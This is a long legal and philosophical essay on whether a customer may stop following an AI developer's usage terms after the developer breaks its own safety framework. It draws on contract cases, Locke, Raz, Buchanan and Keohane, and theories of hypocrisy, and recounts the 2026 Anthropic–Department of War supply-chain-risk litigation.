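*Promissory estoppel* lets someone enforce a promise they gave nothing in return for, if they reasonably relied on it and it would be unjust to leave them with the loss. In *Drennan v Star Paving* (1958), a paving company offered to do the paving for a school for about $7,100. Drennan, a building contractor, used that figure in his own bid and won the job. The paving company then said it had made a mistake and refused to do the work at that price. Drennan had to pay another firm about $10,900, and California's Supreme Court made the paving company pay him the difference.

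Promissory estoppel seems to suit Firm A well, because A gave nothing in return for the safety framework but may have spent a lot of money building software on the model in reliance on it. A would need a clear promise, which it has because the framework names the safeguard. It would also have to show that the developer should have expected customers to act on that promise. The developer would point out that it called the framework voluntary and that A signed a contract excluding outside promises. Courts are also reluctant to apply promissory estoppel where the parties already have a written contract on the same subject.

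If A overcomes all of this, it has a claim against the developer for something like the cost of moving its software to another model. That claim does not end any of A's own duties. Drennan, for example, recovered about $3,800 and still had to build the school.

Section 237 releases a party when the other side fails to deliver what it promised in exchange. Promissory estoppel exists for promises that were not part of an exchange. So if A needs promissory estoppel because the promise was not part of an exchange, A cannot use the breach of that promise to suspend its own duties.

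English law comes closer to what A wants, but for a different kind of promise. In *Central London Property Trust v High Trees House* (1947), a landlord agreed to halve the rent on a block of flats during the Second World War. The judge thought that the landlord could not later claim full rent for the period the promise covered. The tenant could use the promise as a defence because the landlord had promised not to insist on the tenant's duties. A would have a similar defence if the developer had published a statement such as "customers need not follow our usage terms while we are in breach of our framework". A promise to install a cyber safeguard does not mention the customer's duties.

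### Notice, correction and delay

A customer with a good case can still lose it through bad timing. Anthropic's terms give the developer 30 days to correct a breach, and they also require a customer seeking a refund to spend up to 45 days trying to settle the dispute before starting arbitration. The equivalent settlement period in OpenAI's 2025 agreement is 60 days.

A thirty-day period for fixing a breach is poorly suited to dangerous capabilities, though it may be sensible for faulty software. If the developer adds the safeguard on day 29, the breach ends, but anything hackers did in the previous four weeks is not undone. The developer would still owe A compensation for any loss the delay caused, which may be nothing, but A could not end the contract for breach. A developer could even release one model after another without safeguards, fix each within the month, and never give its customers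 grounds to terminate. A's best response would be that the pattern itself amounts to repudiation. Under the *Restatement*, past defaults count towards treating a new one as material.

Safety breaches are often hidden, and the general law is more favorable to customers on this point. A material failure suspends the other side's duties even if that side does not know about it. In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, an employer fires a worker for an inadequate reason, unaware that the worker has already committed a material breach. The worker has no claim for the dismissal. Similarly, if A stopped performing for a poor reason and later learned of the missing safeguard, the safeguard's absence might justify A's decision to stop. That justification would fail if A's poor reason had misled the developer into leaving the real fault uncorrected, and the notice clauses in AI contracts may rule it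 out anyway.

Once a customer knows about the breach, it must choose whether to end the contract or continue with it, and it can choose by its conduct. In *Hong Kong Fir*, Lord Justice Sellers thought it significant that Kawasaki had already accepted the ship and used it to carry cargo across the world. Bruner and O'Connor report a similar rule in construction, where an owner who lets a flawed job reach substantial completion ordinarily loses the right to terminate the contract. A party that continues can still claim damages.

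Under Anthropic's terms, a party does not waive a right by failing to use it or by delaying. This helps A if it hesitates for a few weeks, but a similar clause did not protect the Post Office in *Tele2 International Card Company v Post Office* (2009). Tele2 had failed to provide guarantees from its parent company, and the Post Office continued the contract for almost a year before trying to end it for that reason. The English Court of Appeal held that the Post Office had chosen to continue, and that the clause covered mere delay but not such a choice.

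This makes it hard for A to be released from the clinician rule. If A stops using the model, clinicians have no model recommendations to review. If A keeps using it, A is probably choosing to continue the contract, including the rule. A short period of use while A moves to another supplier should not count as that choice, particularly if A writes to the developer to reserve its rights. But A would still be relying on the contract for access during that period, so it should probably still follow the contract's limits. What Agency B may do with the copy it already has is a separate problem.

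### The cost of being wrong

The greatest danger for a customer is declaring a material breach and then losing the argument. In a 1957 case, the Michigan Supreme Court called the decision to declare one "fraught with peril," as quoted in Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Walker & Co. v. Harrison*. Harrison ran a dry-cleaning business and rented a neon sign for three years. Someone hit it with a tomato, rust and cobwebs appeared, and Harrison stopped paying after the sign company ignored his calls to clean it. The court decided that the company's neglect was not material, so Harrison was the one who had seriously broken the contract. He owed almost the whole three years' rent, about $5,200.

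Kawasaki made the same mistake at much greater expense. Charter rates had fallen sharply by the time it cancelled, so the owners could claim the difference between the old and new rates. An AI customer could look equally opportunistic if it first raised concerns about cyber safety in the week a rival halved its prices.

Firm A's risk depends on how it acts on its belief. It has already paid for the year, so if it stops using the model and asks for its money back, the worst likely result is that it gets no refund and pays some legal costs. A customer that still owes part of a minimum commitment could have to pay the rest.

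If A keeps the model and drops the clinicians, it risks far more. If it is wrong about being released, it could lose many times the $1.2 million it paid. Suppose the model recommends the wrong dose, nobody checks it, and an injured patient sues both companies. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer must defend Anthropic against claims arising from use that violates the *Usage Policy*, and must pay what the court awards. The usual limit on liability does not apply to this duty. Anthropic would lose this protection to the extent that the patient's claim arose from its own breach of the agreement, but a missing safeguard against hackers did not cause the wrong dose. OpenAI's 2025 agreement contains a similar duty, and also removes the exclusion of liability for indirect losses when a customer breaks the restrictions on use.

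### What Firm A can do on ordinary terms

Under ordinary terms, the developer has not promised A that it will follow its safety framework, and A's duties do not depend on whether it does. A's best chance of proving a material breach may be a general promise to obey the law. In Anthropic's terms, each side promises to comply with the laws that apply to it, which for Anthropic means the laws on providing its services. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If A had signed terms like Anthropic's with one of these developers, it could argue that violating the framework violated the Act and therefore breached the contract.

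The argument is untested and faces several objections. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act, so an arbitrator might doubt that a general clause gives every customer a way to enforce it. The developer could say that the Act regulates how it manages catastrophic risks and isn't a law on providing services to A. The rule it broke might also be outside its statutory framework, because developers can keep that framework separate from their voluntary one. Even if A overcame these objections, the arbitrator would still have to weigh the five factors, and A would still have a working model.

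Misrepresentation is the more promising route to a refund if A signed after the release and can show that the framework influenced its choice. If A signed earlier, it has two realistic options. It can claim its wasted spending under promissory estoppel, though that claim is uncertain, or it can use any termination right in the contract, which may not include a refund.

A's safest course is much the same in each case. It should tell the developer in writing which safeguard is missing, reserve its rights, and begin moving its clinics to another model. It should keep a clinician reviewing every recommendation until the move is finished.

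## The view that broken commitments cost a developer its right to set limits

Under contract law, Firm A has little chance of dropping its clinicians while it keeps the model. Some people would argue that a company that ignores its own safety rules has no right to tell a clinic how to use AI safely, whatever A signed. This objection concerns the developer's authority, so it could succeed even if the developer never promised A anything.

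In steps, the argument is:

1. A developer asks others to accept its limits on use because it understands the dangers of its models and because it follows safety rules itself.
2. Others should defer to those limits only as far as these two grounds hold.
3. A serious breach of the developer's safety framework destroys at least one of the grounds.
4. After a serious breach, therefore, others no longer owe the developer deference.

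*Deference* here means following a limit because the developer set it, whether or not the limit seems sensible.

Step 1 fairly describes how developers defend their limits in public. Anthropic, for example, treats enforcing its usage terms as a safety measure. In court, a developer would instead rely on the customer's signed agreement.

Step 3 is plausible, but different breaches weaken different grounds for the developer's right to set limits. Firm A's developer rated its new model correctly and then released it anyway, which gives A good reason to doubt that the developer is bound by its own rules, but no new reason to doubt its expertise. If a developer instead missed a dangerous ability through careless testing, that would cast doubt on its expertise but not on whether its rules bind it.

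The argument depends mostly on the word "only" in step 2. Firm A promised to have a clinician check the model's recommendations, and the check protects patients. If either fact is reason enough to keep the clinician, A must do so even if nobody owes the developer deference.

Philosophers have mostly treated questions like this as questions of *legitimacy*, meaning a body's right to set rules for others, as distinct from its power to do so. They usually had governments in mind, and their theories apply to software companies better in some respects than in others.

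### Power held on trust

The English philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that people give lawmakers power only to protect their lives, liberty and possessions. In his view, lawmakers who plainly neglect or oppose that purpose forfeit the power, which returns to the people who gave it. He wrote that if lawmakers try to enslave the people or seize their property, the people are "absolved from any farther Obedience".

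Locke's argument would be a good model for step 3 only if someone had given the developer its power on trust, and it is hard to say who did. Customers accepted the usage terms to get a model, and the public had no say. Locke let the people judge whether their rulers had honored their trust because whoever appoints a deputy may also dismiss him, but Firm A did not appoint the developer.

California's law comes closer to a trust, because it lets the largest developers write the safety frameworks they must follow. A developer that broke its framework would be abusing a freedom the legislature had left it. The legislature could take that freedom away, but the breach would not give A the right to do so.

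Locke also set a high bar for forfeiture. He expected people to put up with "great mistakes" and many bad laws, and to revolt only after a long series of abuses that all pointed the same way. He compared them to a passenger who concludes that his captain is taking him to Algiers when the ship keeps returning to that course after every detour for bad weather or repairs. One missing safeguard would not show such a pattern, but releasing five models in a row without their safeguards might.

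Even then, Locke wanted injured people to use the courts where they could. He held that a man may kill a robber who threatens him with a sword, since no court can give him back his life. He may not use force against someone who refuses to return £100 left in his care, even if that is far more than the robber wanted, because he can sue for it. Firm A's dispute over its prepaid fees resembles the £100 case. The strangers whom the missing safeguard should have protected from hackers may be in a worse position, since many of them will never find out whom to sue.

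### Authority as useful guidance

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He argued that authorities are justified when they help people do what they already have reason to do, a view he called the service conception.

Raz's main test is the *normal justification thesis*, which he had set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). One person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by treating the first person's instructions as binding than by deciding alone. For example, a captain entering an unfamiliar harbour does well to obey the local pilot, because the captain already wants to avoid the rocks and the pilot knows where they are. The captain would lose most of this benefit if he treated each instruction as one more opinion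 to weigh against his own guesses.

On Raz's account, authority can vary from person to person and from subject to subject. Firm A already has reason to avoid harming patients, and the developer may know from its tests how often the model gets a dose wrong. If A's patients are safer when A follows the clinician rule than when A relies on its own judgement, the developer has some authority over A on that point. The developer may have none over a large hospital that runs better tests of its own.

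This is a problem for the argument from broken commitments, because a developer that breaks its own safety rules may still know which uses are dangerous. The missing cyber safeguard gives A very little reason to think that the clinician rule is bad advice. It may even be a reason for A to be more careful than the terms require. The developer has shown that it will accept more risk than its own rules allow in order to release a product, so its limits on profitable uses are more likely to be too loose than too strict.

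The same reasoning does not apply to terms that mainly serve the developer's business, such as a ban on using a model to build a rival one. Customers had little safety reason to defer to those terms even before the breach.

Hiding a breach would do more damage than the breach. Under the service conception, people must be able to find out whether an authority passes the test, and Placani (2021) argues that there is good reason to doubt they can. This doubt applies with some force to AI, since Stelling and colleagues found safety commitments too vague for outsiders to check. A customer that learns of a hidden breach has to wonder what else the developer has hidden, such as test results about medical errors.

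Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, raises the deeper objection to this approach that better judgement does not entitle anyone to give orders. A dietician may know better than I do what I should eat for lunch, but she can't order me to eat it. If that is right, expertise never gave the developer a right to command anyone, and the developer's defenders need another basis for that right, such as the customer's agreement.

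### Institutions that nobody elected

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for people who never voted for those bodies. They define legitimacy as the right to rule, where ruling includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. A developer does both when it publishes usage terms and suspends the accounts of customers who ignore them.

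They proposed three main tests for such bodies. An institution must not persistently violate basic human rights, it must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and it must have *integrity*, meaning that its conduct roughly matches the procedures and goals it proclaims. They did not think such bodies had to be democratic, because the world has no shared political community that could run them democratically. They also thought the consent of governments was not enough, since many governments abuse their own citizens.

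The argument's best support is Buchanan and Keohane's integrity test, under which a "pattern of egregious disparity" between an institution's performance and its stated procedures or goals seriously calls its legitimacy into question. Their main example is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil under sanctions to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Buchanan and Keohane thought the most damning charge was that the UN bodies responsible for the program had not followed the UN's own accountability procedures.

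On this view, when an institution breaks its own rules, that suggests its leaders are untrustworthy or grossly incompetent and that it has no way of correcting them. Outsiders then have little reason to expect the benefits that justified the institution. A developer fits this description fairly well if it knowingly releases a model without a required safeguard and its board does nothing.

But the test requires a serious pattern of breaches. Buchanan and Keohane treat their criteria as matters of degree, so an institution's claim is stronger the more of them it meets and the better it meets them. On this view, a single breach would weaken the developer's authority without ending it. They also allow that an institution without integrity might remain legitimate if it protects basic human rights and the alternatives are worse. A developer could use this against Agency B by arguing that if only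 the usage terms stop B from tracking people without their consent, a flawed developer may still be a better protector than none.

Buchanan and Keohane's approach is practical for customers, who can rarely see what a developer does internally. They point out that it is often easier to notice an institution refusing to answer questions than to discover whether it has broken its own procedures. They would presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withheld the information outsiders need to judge it. Firm A could therefore ask the developer why the safeguard is missing, and treat months of silence as itself evidence against the developer. Anthropic's published account of its late safety tests would count in its favour.

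All this assumes that a theory about international bodies also applies to companies. Buchanan and Keohane mention corporations among the actors whose abuses these bodies help to limit, which is a different role. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, examined whether private rule-makers face different requirements. He argued that the requirements for legitimacy depend on the communities that must accept an institution's authority and on the wider norms around them. If so, a developer might satisfy its business customers, who mostly want competence, but fail to satisfy members of the public, who want a say.

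### Hypocrisy and the right to complain

*Standing* is a party's entitlement to demand that others comply with a rule, or to blame them for not complying. It differs from legitimacy because a party can lack standing even when the rule itself is good. If my neighbour regularly parks across my drive, I may tell him to keep quiet when he complains that I park across his, but neither of us should be doing it.

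In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen described two ways to silence a critic without defending what one did. One can reply that the critic has done the same sort of thing, or that the critic helped to bring it about. A customer could use the second reply if its developer had misled it about what the usage terms allowed. Firm A cannot use it, because the missing cyber safeguard did not contribute to A's decision to drop its clinicians.

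R. Jay Wallace (2010) argued that hypocritical blame is wrong because hypocrites expose other people to criticism while shielding themselves from it, and so treat their own interests as more important than everyone else's.

Fritz and Miller argue in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018) that hypocrites lose the right to blame. They imagine Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on a law school entrance test, after which Jeff scolds Kate. Jeff is a hypocrite if he is disposed to blame others for cheating but not himself, and has no good reason for the difference. He then treats himself as exempt from a rule that applies to everybody, which amounts to denying that people are morally equal. But our right to blame one another rests on that equality, so Jeff forfeits his right by rejecting it, much as a son who disowns his parents can't later claim his inheritance as their son.

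The philosopher Macalester Bell objects that people also blame each other in mean or arrogant ways, and nobody thinks they lose the right to blame by doing so. Bell adds that we can learn from a hypocrite's criticism. Fritz and Miller reply that arrogant people need not exempt themselves from the rule they accuse others of breaking, and that blame can be useful even when the person blaming has no right to it. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the appeal to equality against philosophers who think hypocrites lose the right to blame for some other reason.

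On Fritz and Miller's account, hypocrites lose standing only for the norm they broke, which creates a problem for Firm A. The developer broke a rule about releasing models without safeguards, and A wants to break a rule about medical review. These count as the same norm only if we describe it broadly, as something like "keep your safety commitments". That broad description seems fair if the developer accuses A of breaking its word, but much less fair if the developer only warns A that a patient could get the wrong dose.

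The developer's conduct after its breach also matters. Fritz and Miller think that people who blame themselves as readily as they blame others keep their standing, even if they go on failing. Their example is Nina, who often lies out of weakness and feels awful each time. A company has no such feelings, so the comparison is rough, but we can look at whether it applies its rules to itself as it does to others. A developer that suspends a customer over one unreviewed recommendation while still selling its own unsafe model has exempted itself from its rules. If it withdrew the model and published an account of what went wrong, the charge of hypocrisy would be much weaker.

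*The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* (2018) offers a rival theory that may be less forgiving, because it ties hypocrisy to the speaker's commitments. On this theory, a developer that apologises sincerely for its fifth identical breach may still be hypocritical, because a company committed to the rule would probably have followed it by then.

Even if the developer loses its standing, Ori Herstein explains in *Understanding Standing* (2017) why this may change little. A demand from someone entitled to make it normally gives us a new reason to act, in addition to those we already had. If the speaker lacks standing, we may ignore the demand and the reason it would have added, but our earlier reasons remain. When a father who smokes lectures his teenage daughter about cigarettes, she can tell him to mind his own business, but cigarettes are still just as bad for her.

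Firm A can answer the developer with "who are you to tell me?", but that doesn't answer a patient. Firm A should also take the developer's accusations seriously enough to check them. According to *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter*, a speaker's lack of standing gives us reason to suspect that the blame is inaccurate or out of proportion. That suspicion is a reason to look again at the evidence, which may show that the developer is right.

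American and English law have a similar doctrine, *unclean hands*, under which a judge may refuse an injunction to someone who has behaved badly. In *Keystone Driller v General Excavator* (1933), a patent owner had paid a man to keep quiet about earlier work that might have defeated its patent. It won one case, then used that win in lawsuits against other companies. The US Supreme Court threw those lawsuits out, but stressed that the misconduct must bear on the claim before the court. A missing cyber safeguard has no obvious bearing on medical review, or on Agency B's promise not to track people.

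### Critics who deny developers moral authority

Two writings from April 2026 deny AI companies moral authority, and neither depends on a broken safety commitment.

Scott Rutter, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026) that Anthropic can't credibly claim moral authority over military uses of its technology. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. As his main evidence, Rutter says Anthropic has still kept building and selling AI as fast as it can, without waiting for the retraining and income support that Amodei considers necessary. He adds that Anthropic agreed to missile and cyber defence work, so its objections to other military uses look to him like risk management presented as ethics.

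Amodei predicted job losses but did not promise to prevent them, so none of this is a breach. The charge of hypocrisy is also rather weak, because Anthropic was not blaming the military for putting people out of work. Rutter's stronger complaint is that private contracts now settle questions about war that public institutions should decide, but that would apply equally to a company with a spotless record. He rejects Anthropic as the speaker but accepts that its concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance are legitimate, which is the separation between speaker and reasons that Herstein describes.

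*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI, from state courts' use of sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of leading developers, as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six qualities. It rates the voluntary commitments, which include Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks, as failing on legitimacy and three other qualities.

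Rost questions developers' legitimacy because they choose the risks, write the standards and judge their own results without authorisation from any democratic body. A developer that kept every promise would get the same rating for legitimacy. Rost also criticises Anthropic for revising its policy in 2025 in ways that outside observers thought weakened it, but that was an amendment rather than a breach, and he discusses it under accountability.

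Rost's rating is debatable. His test is whether decision-makers publicly justify their decisions in terms that the people affected could reasonably accept. Developers publish long explanations of their safety policies, so another rater might choose "strained". Rost acknowledges that he was the only rater and that others could disagree, especially about borderline cases, and he presents his overall findings as hypotheses. He was also asking whether self-regulation protects the public, not whether a paying customer should follow its contract.

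If he is right, though, his conclusion creates a problem for the argument from broken commitments, because a developer can't lose authority over others that it never had. Critics who think self-made rules are illegitimate should object to developers' limits before any breach, and a breach would mainly illustrate their objection.

### Where the lost authority goes

Even if a breach ends the developer's authority, it doesn't follow that Firm A acquires it. If a football referee takes a bribe, the players have good reason to stop accepting his decisions, but the striker doesn't become the referee, and the rule against handling the ball still applies to him.

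Locke said explicitly that power rulers forfeit returns to the community as a whole, and never to individuals while the society lasts. Rutter, a harsh critic of Anthropic, similarly opposes letting its customer, the US Department of War, dictate terms unchecked. He wants a standing panel of people from industry, the military, government and civil society to set binding standards.

Defenders of the argument can answer that A wants only to be free of a rule, not to rule anyone, and that people normally regain their earlier freedom when a rule-maker loses authority. This answer is reasonable when the developer gives orders to someone who has no agreement with it. If a developer announced that no hospital should use AI for diagnosis, a hospital that uses a rival's model could ignore the announcement, and could do so more confidently after a breach.

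This argument is weaker for Firm A, which had no right to use the model before it accepted the terms. The terms gave A permission and limits together, so returning to its earlier position would mean giving up both, which A can already do by leaving. Patients' claims to proper care also don't come from the developer. A clinic owed them that care before the model existed and will still owe it if the developer goes bankrupt.

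### Ownership and consent

A developer might reply that it doesn't need legitimacy to set limits. A chain smoker can forbid guests to smoke in her house because it is her house, even if she is no expert on tobacco and ignores her own doctor's advice. On this view, a developer may lend out its model on whatever lawful conditions it likes, and customers who dislike them can go elsewhere.

Much of the business world sees usage terms this way. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes usage restrictions as extremely common and notes that a buyer who dislikes a contract can look for another. Robert Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who defended Anthropic in that dispute, thinks most people agree that the Pentagon could properly have ended the contract, but he objected to the Pentagon's attempt to punish the company for refusing new terms.

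The reply is a direct objection to step 2, and Buchanan and Keohane's own work supports it. They call a reason to follow a rule regardless of its merits *content-independent*, and give the example of a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules. The member doesn't have to think that each rule, or the committee, is wise. Firm A is in much the same position. It agreed to the clinician rule, and that agreement is still a reason to follow the rule after the firm has lost its good opinion of the developer.

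Ownership and consent justify a developer's terms only up to a point. Agreement carries less weight when someone has no real choice, and Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a poor country joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily when staying out would do it so much harm. A small software firm that must choose among a few large developers with similar terms could make a milder version of the same complaint. Its complaint would be stronger if the firm had already built its whole product on the model when the terms changed.

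Ownership can also start to resemble government. In *Marsh v Alabama* (1946), a shipbuilding company owned a town, including its streets, and the authorities prosecuted Grace Marsh for trespass because she handed out religious leaflets on a pavement there without permission. The US Supreme Court overturned her conviction, reasoning that the more owners open their property to the public, the more the public's rights limit their own. American courts have since read the decision narrowly, and in 2020 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to YouTube. The decision did not depend on the company breaking any promise, so it supports objections to excessive private power more than objections to a breach.

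Legitimacy matters most where a customer has agreed to accept the developer's later judgement as well as fixed rules. For example, developers can change their terms unilaterally, and OpenAI decides whether to approve national security uses. Such a customer trusts the developer to use its discretion honestly, and a deliberate breach is a good reason to trust it less.

Firm A, for example, agreed not to use the model for medical decisions without a clinician. Suppose the developer now claims that reminding a patient to take her tablets is a medical decision. Before the breach, A might have accepted this because the developer seemed careful and knew its model well. Now A can reasonably ask for evidence, and go to an arbitrator if it gets none. But anyone can tell without the developer's opinion that the rule applies when the model recommends changing the patient's dose.

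## The view that limits on public bodies were never the developer's to impose

Agency B agreed not to use its copy of the model to track people without their consent. But B is part of the state, and some people think that elected officials and the law should decide what public bodies do with AI, and that suppliers should not add limits of their own. If they are right, the developer's breach changes nothing for B, because the developer never had the authority to limit what B does.

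This view could mean that public bodies should refuse to sign contracts containing such limits. It could also mean that the limits have no force even after a public body has signed. B has already signed, so only the second claim would help it. The main dispute on this subject so far, between Anthropic and the US Department of War, was mostly about the first. ("Department of War" is the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025.)

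### The case for leaving limits to government

In a social media post on 27 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. About an hour earlier, President Trump had posted that the company wanted to make the Department of War obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reproduces both posts. It also quotes a calmer memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, which objected to terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

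The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, makes a narrower argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He is concerned about the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

Both arguments are somewhat persuasive. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. An army that used five models under five sets of terms would also have to train its staff on which tasks each model's terms allowed. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage policy, but few people would want a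 commander to have to wait for a supplier's permission.

The usual reply is that a supplier who refuses a sale isn't governing anyone. If a quarry owner won't sell stone for a new prison, the government can buy it from another quarry, and prison policy stays the same. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in May 2026 that a government that distrusted Anthropic's model could stop doing business with the company, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lawfare, a legal affairs site, published a similar argument that the government needs no extraordinary powers to drop a supplier. TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade associations filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

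Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, so the two sides agree on more than the social media posts suggest. They disagree about whether a supplier may sell to the government and still limit how it uses the product. The quarry owner's position is harder to defend if he sells the stone and then forbids the government to build a prison with it.

Even then, the government can agree to his condition, as public bodies regularly do with private owners. A town council that rents a church hall for meetings may have to promise not to serve alcohol there. In *Lynch v United States* (1934), the US Supreme Court held that the law governing private contracts also generally governs the federal government's duties under its own contracts.

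*United States v Winstar* (1996) concerned a conflict between such a contract and public policy. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress largely abolished that treatment in 1989, leaving some of the banks with less capital than the law required. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress could change the rules, but held that the government had to pay for breaking its promise. Similarly, a legislature could order Agency B to track people despite B's contract, and the developer might then claim damages, unless B's promise had been void from the start.

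### How the dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work.

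The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary businesses. By January 2026 it allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department didn't treat these limits as a security problem at the time, and it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

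The department was in much the same position as Agency B. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The contract was the only safeguard against the two prohibited uses, and the department could probably have broken it without Anthropic finding out.

Instead, the department asked for a different contract. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his officials to put a similar term in every department contract for AI services. Such a term, called an *any-lawful-use clause*, lets a government customer use a model for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

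Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits mainly on technical grounds. He did not think Claude was reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and he argued that AI allowed a kind of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He told the department that he was relying on what Anthropic knew about its models, not questioning the military's expertise. But the company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and a general could reasonably ask why Anthropic's values should decide the matter.

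Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its contractors or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

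Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some of them to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and prohibited companies that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This would have barred a military caterer from using Claude even to write its menus.

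Hegseth signed the formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the two statutes go directly to a federal appeals court, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. Both statutes let the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, but they define the danger differently.

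| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2011 law on military purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last item in the list of harmful acts | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
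| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The department won 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. In a memorandum, the department had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin found no earlier record of it treating the company as a supply chain risk. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had worked under the same limits for two years.

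Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice of the charges and a chance to answer before acting. The main charge was that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a military operation. The company could easily have explained that this was impossible, and the government stopped defending the claim once litigation began. In the other case, Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive one determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

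Lin held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary, however stubborn. The department had also failed to explain why milder measures wouldn't work. Michael had written the risk assessment while he was negotiating with the company, although the regulations gave that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. Its lawyers told the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the department, as Mondaq reported.

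Supporters of the department's position can accept much of this ruling. Lin protected Anthropic's right to argue for its limits in public but did not rule that the department had to accept them. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war. Axios reported that at the May hearing the government's lawyer made trust the main issue and warned that Anthropic might introduce new red lines.

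Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

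The majority's reading could affect every AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. If the department decides it needs something a model refuses to do, the refusal can now help make the developer a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could use the Act against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. In the majority's defence, an unexpected refusal during an operation is dangerous whatever the developer's reasons.

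Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had harshly criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

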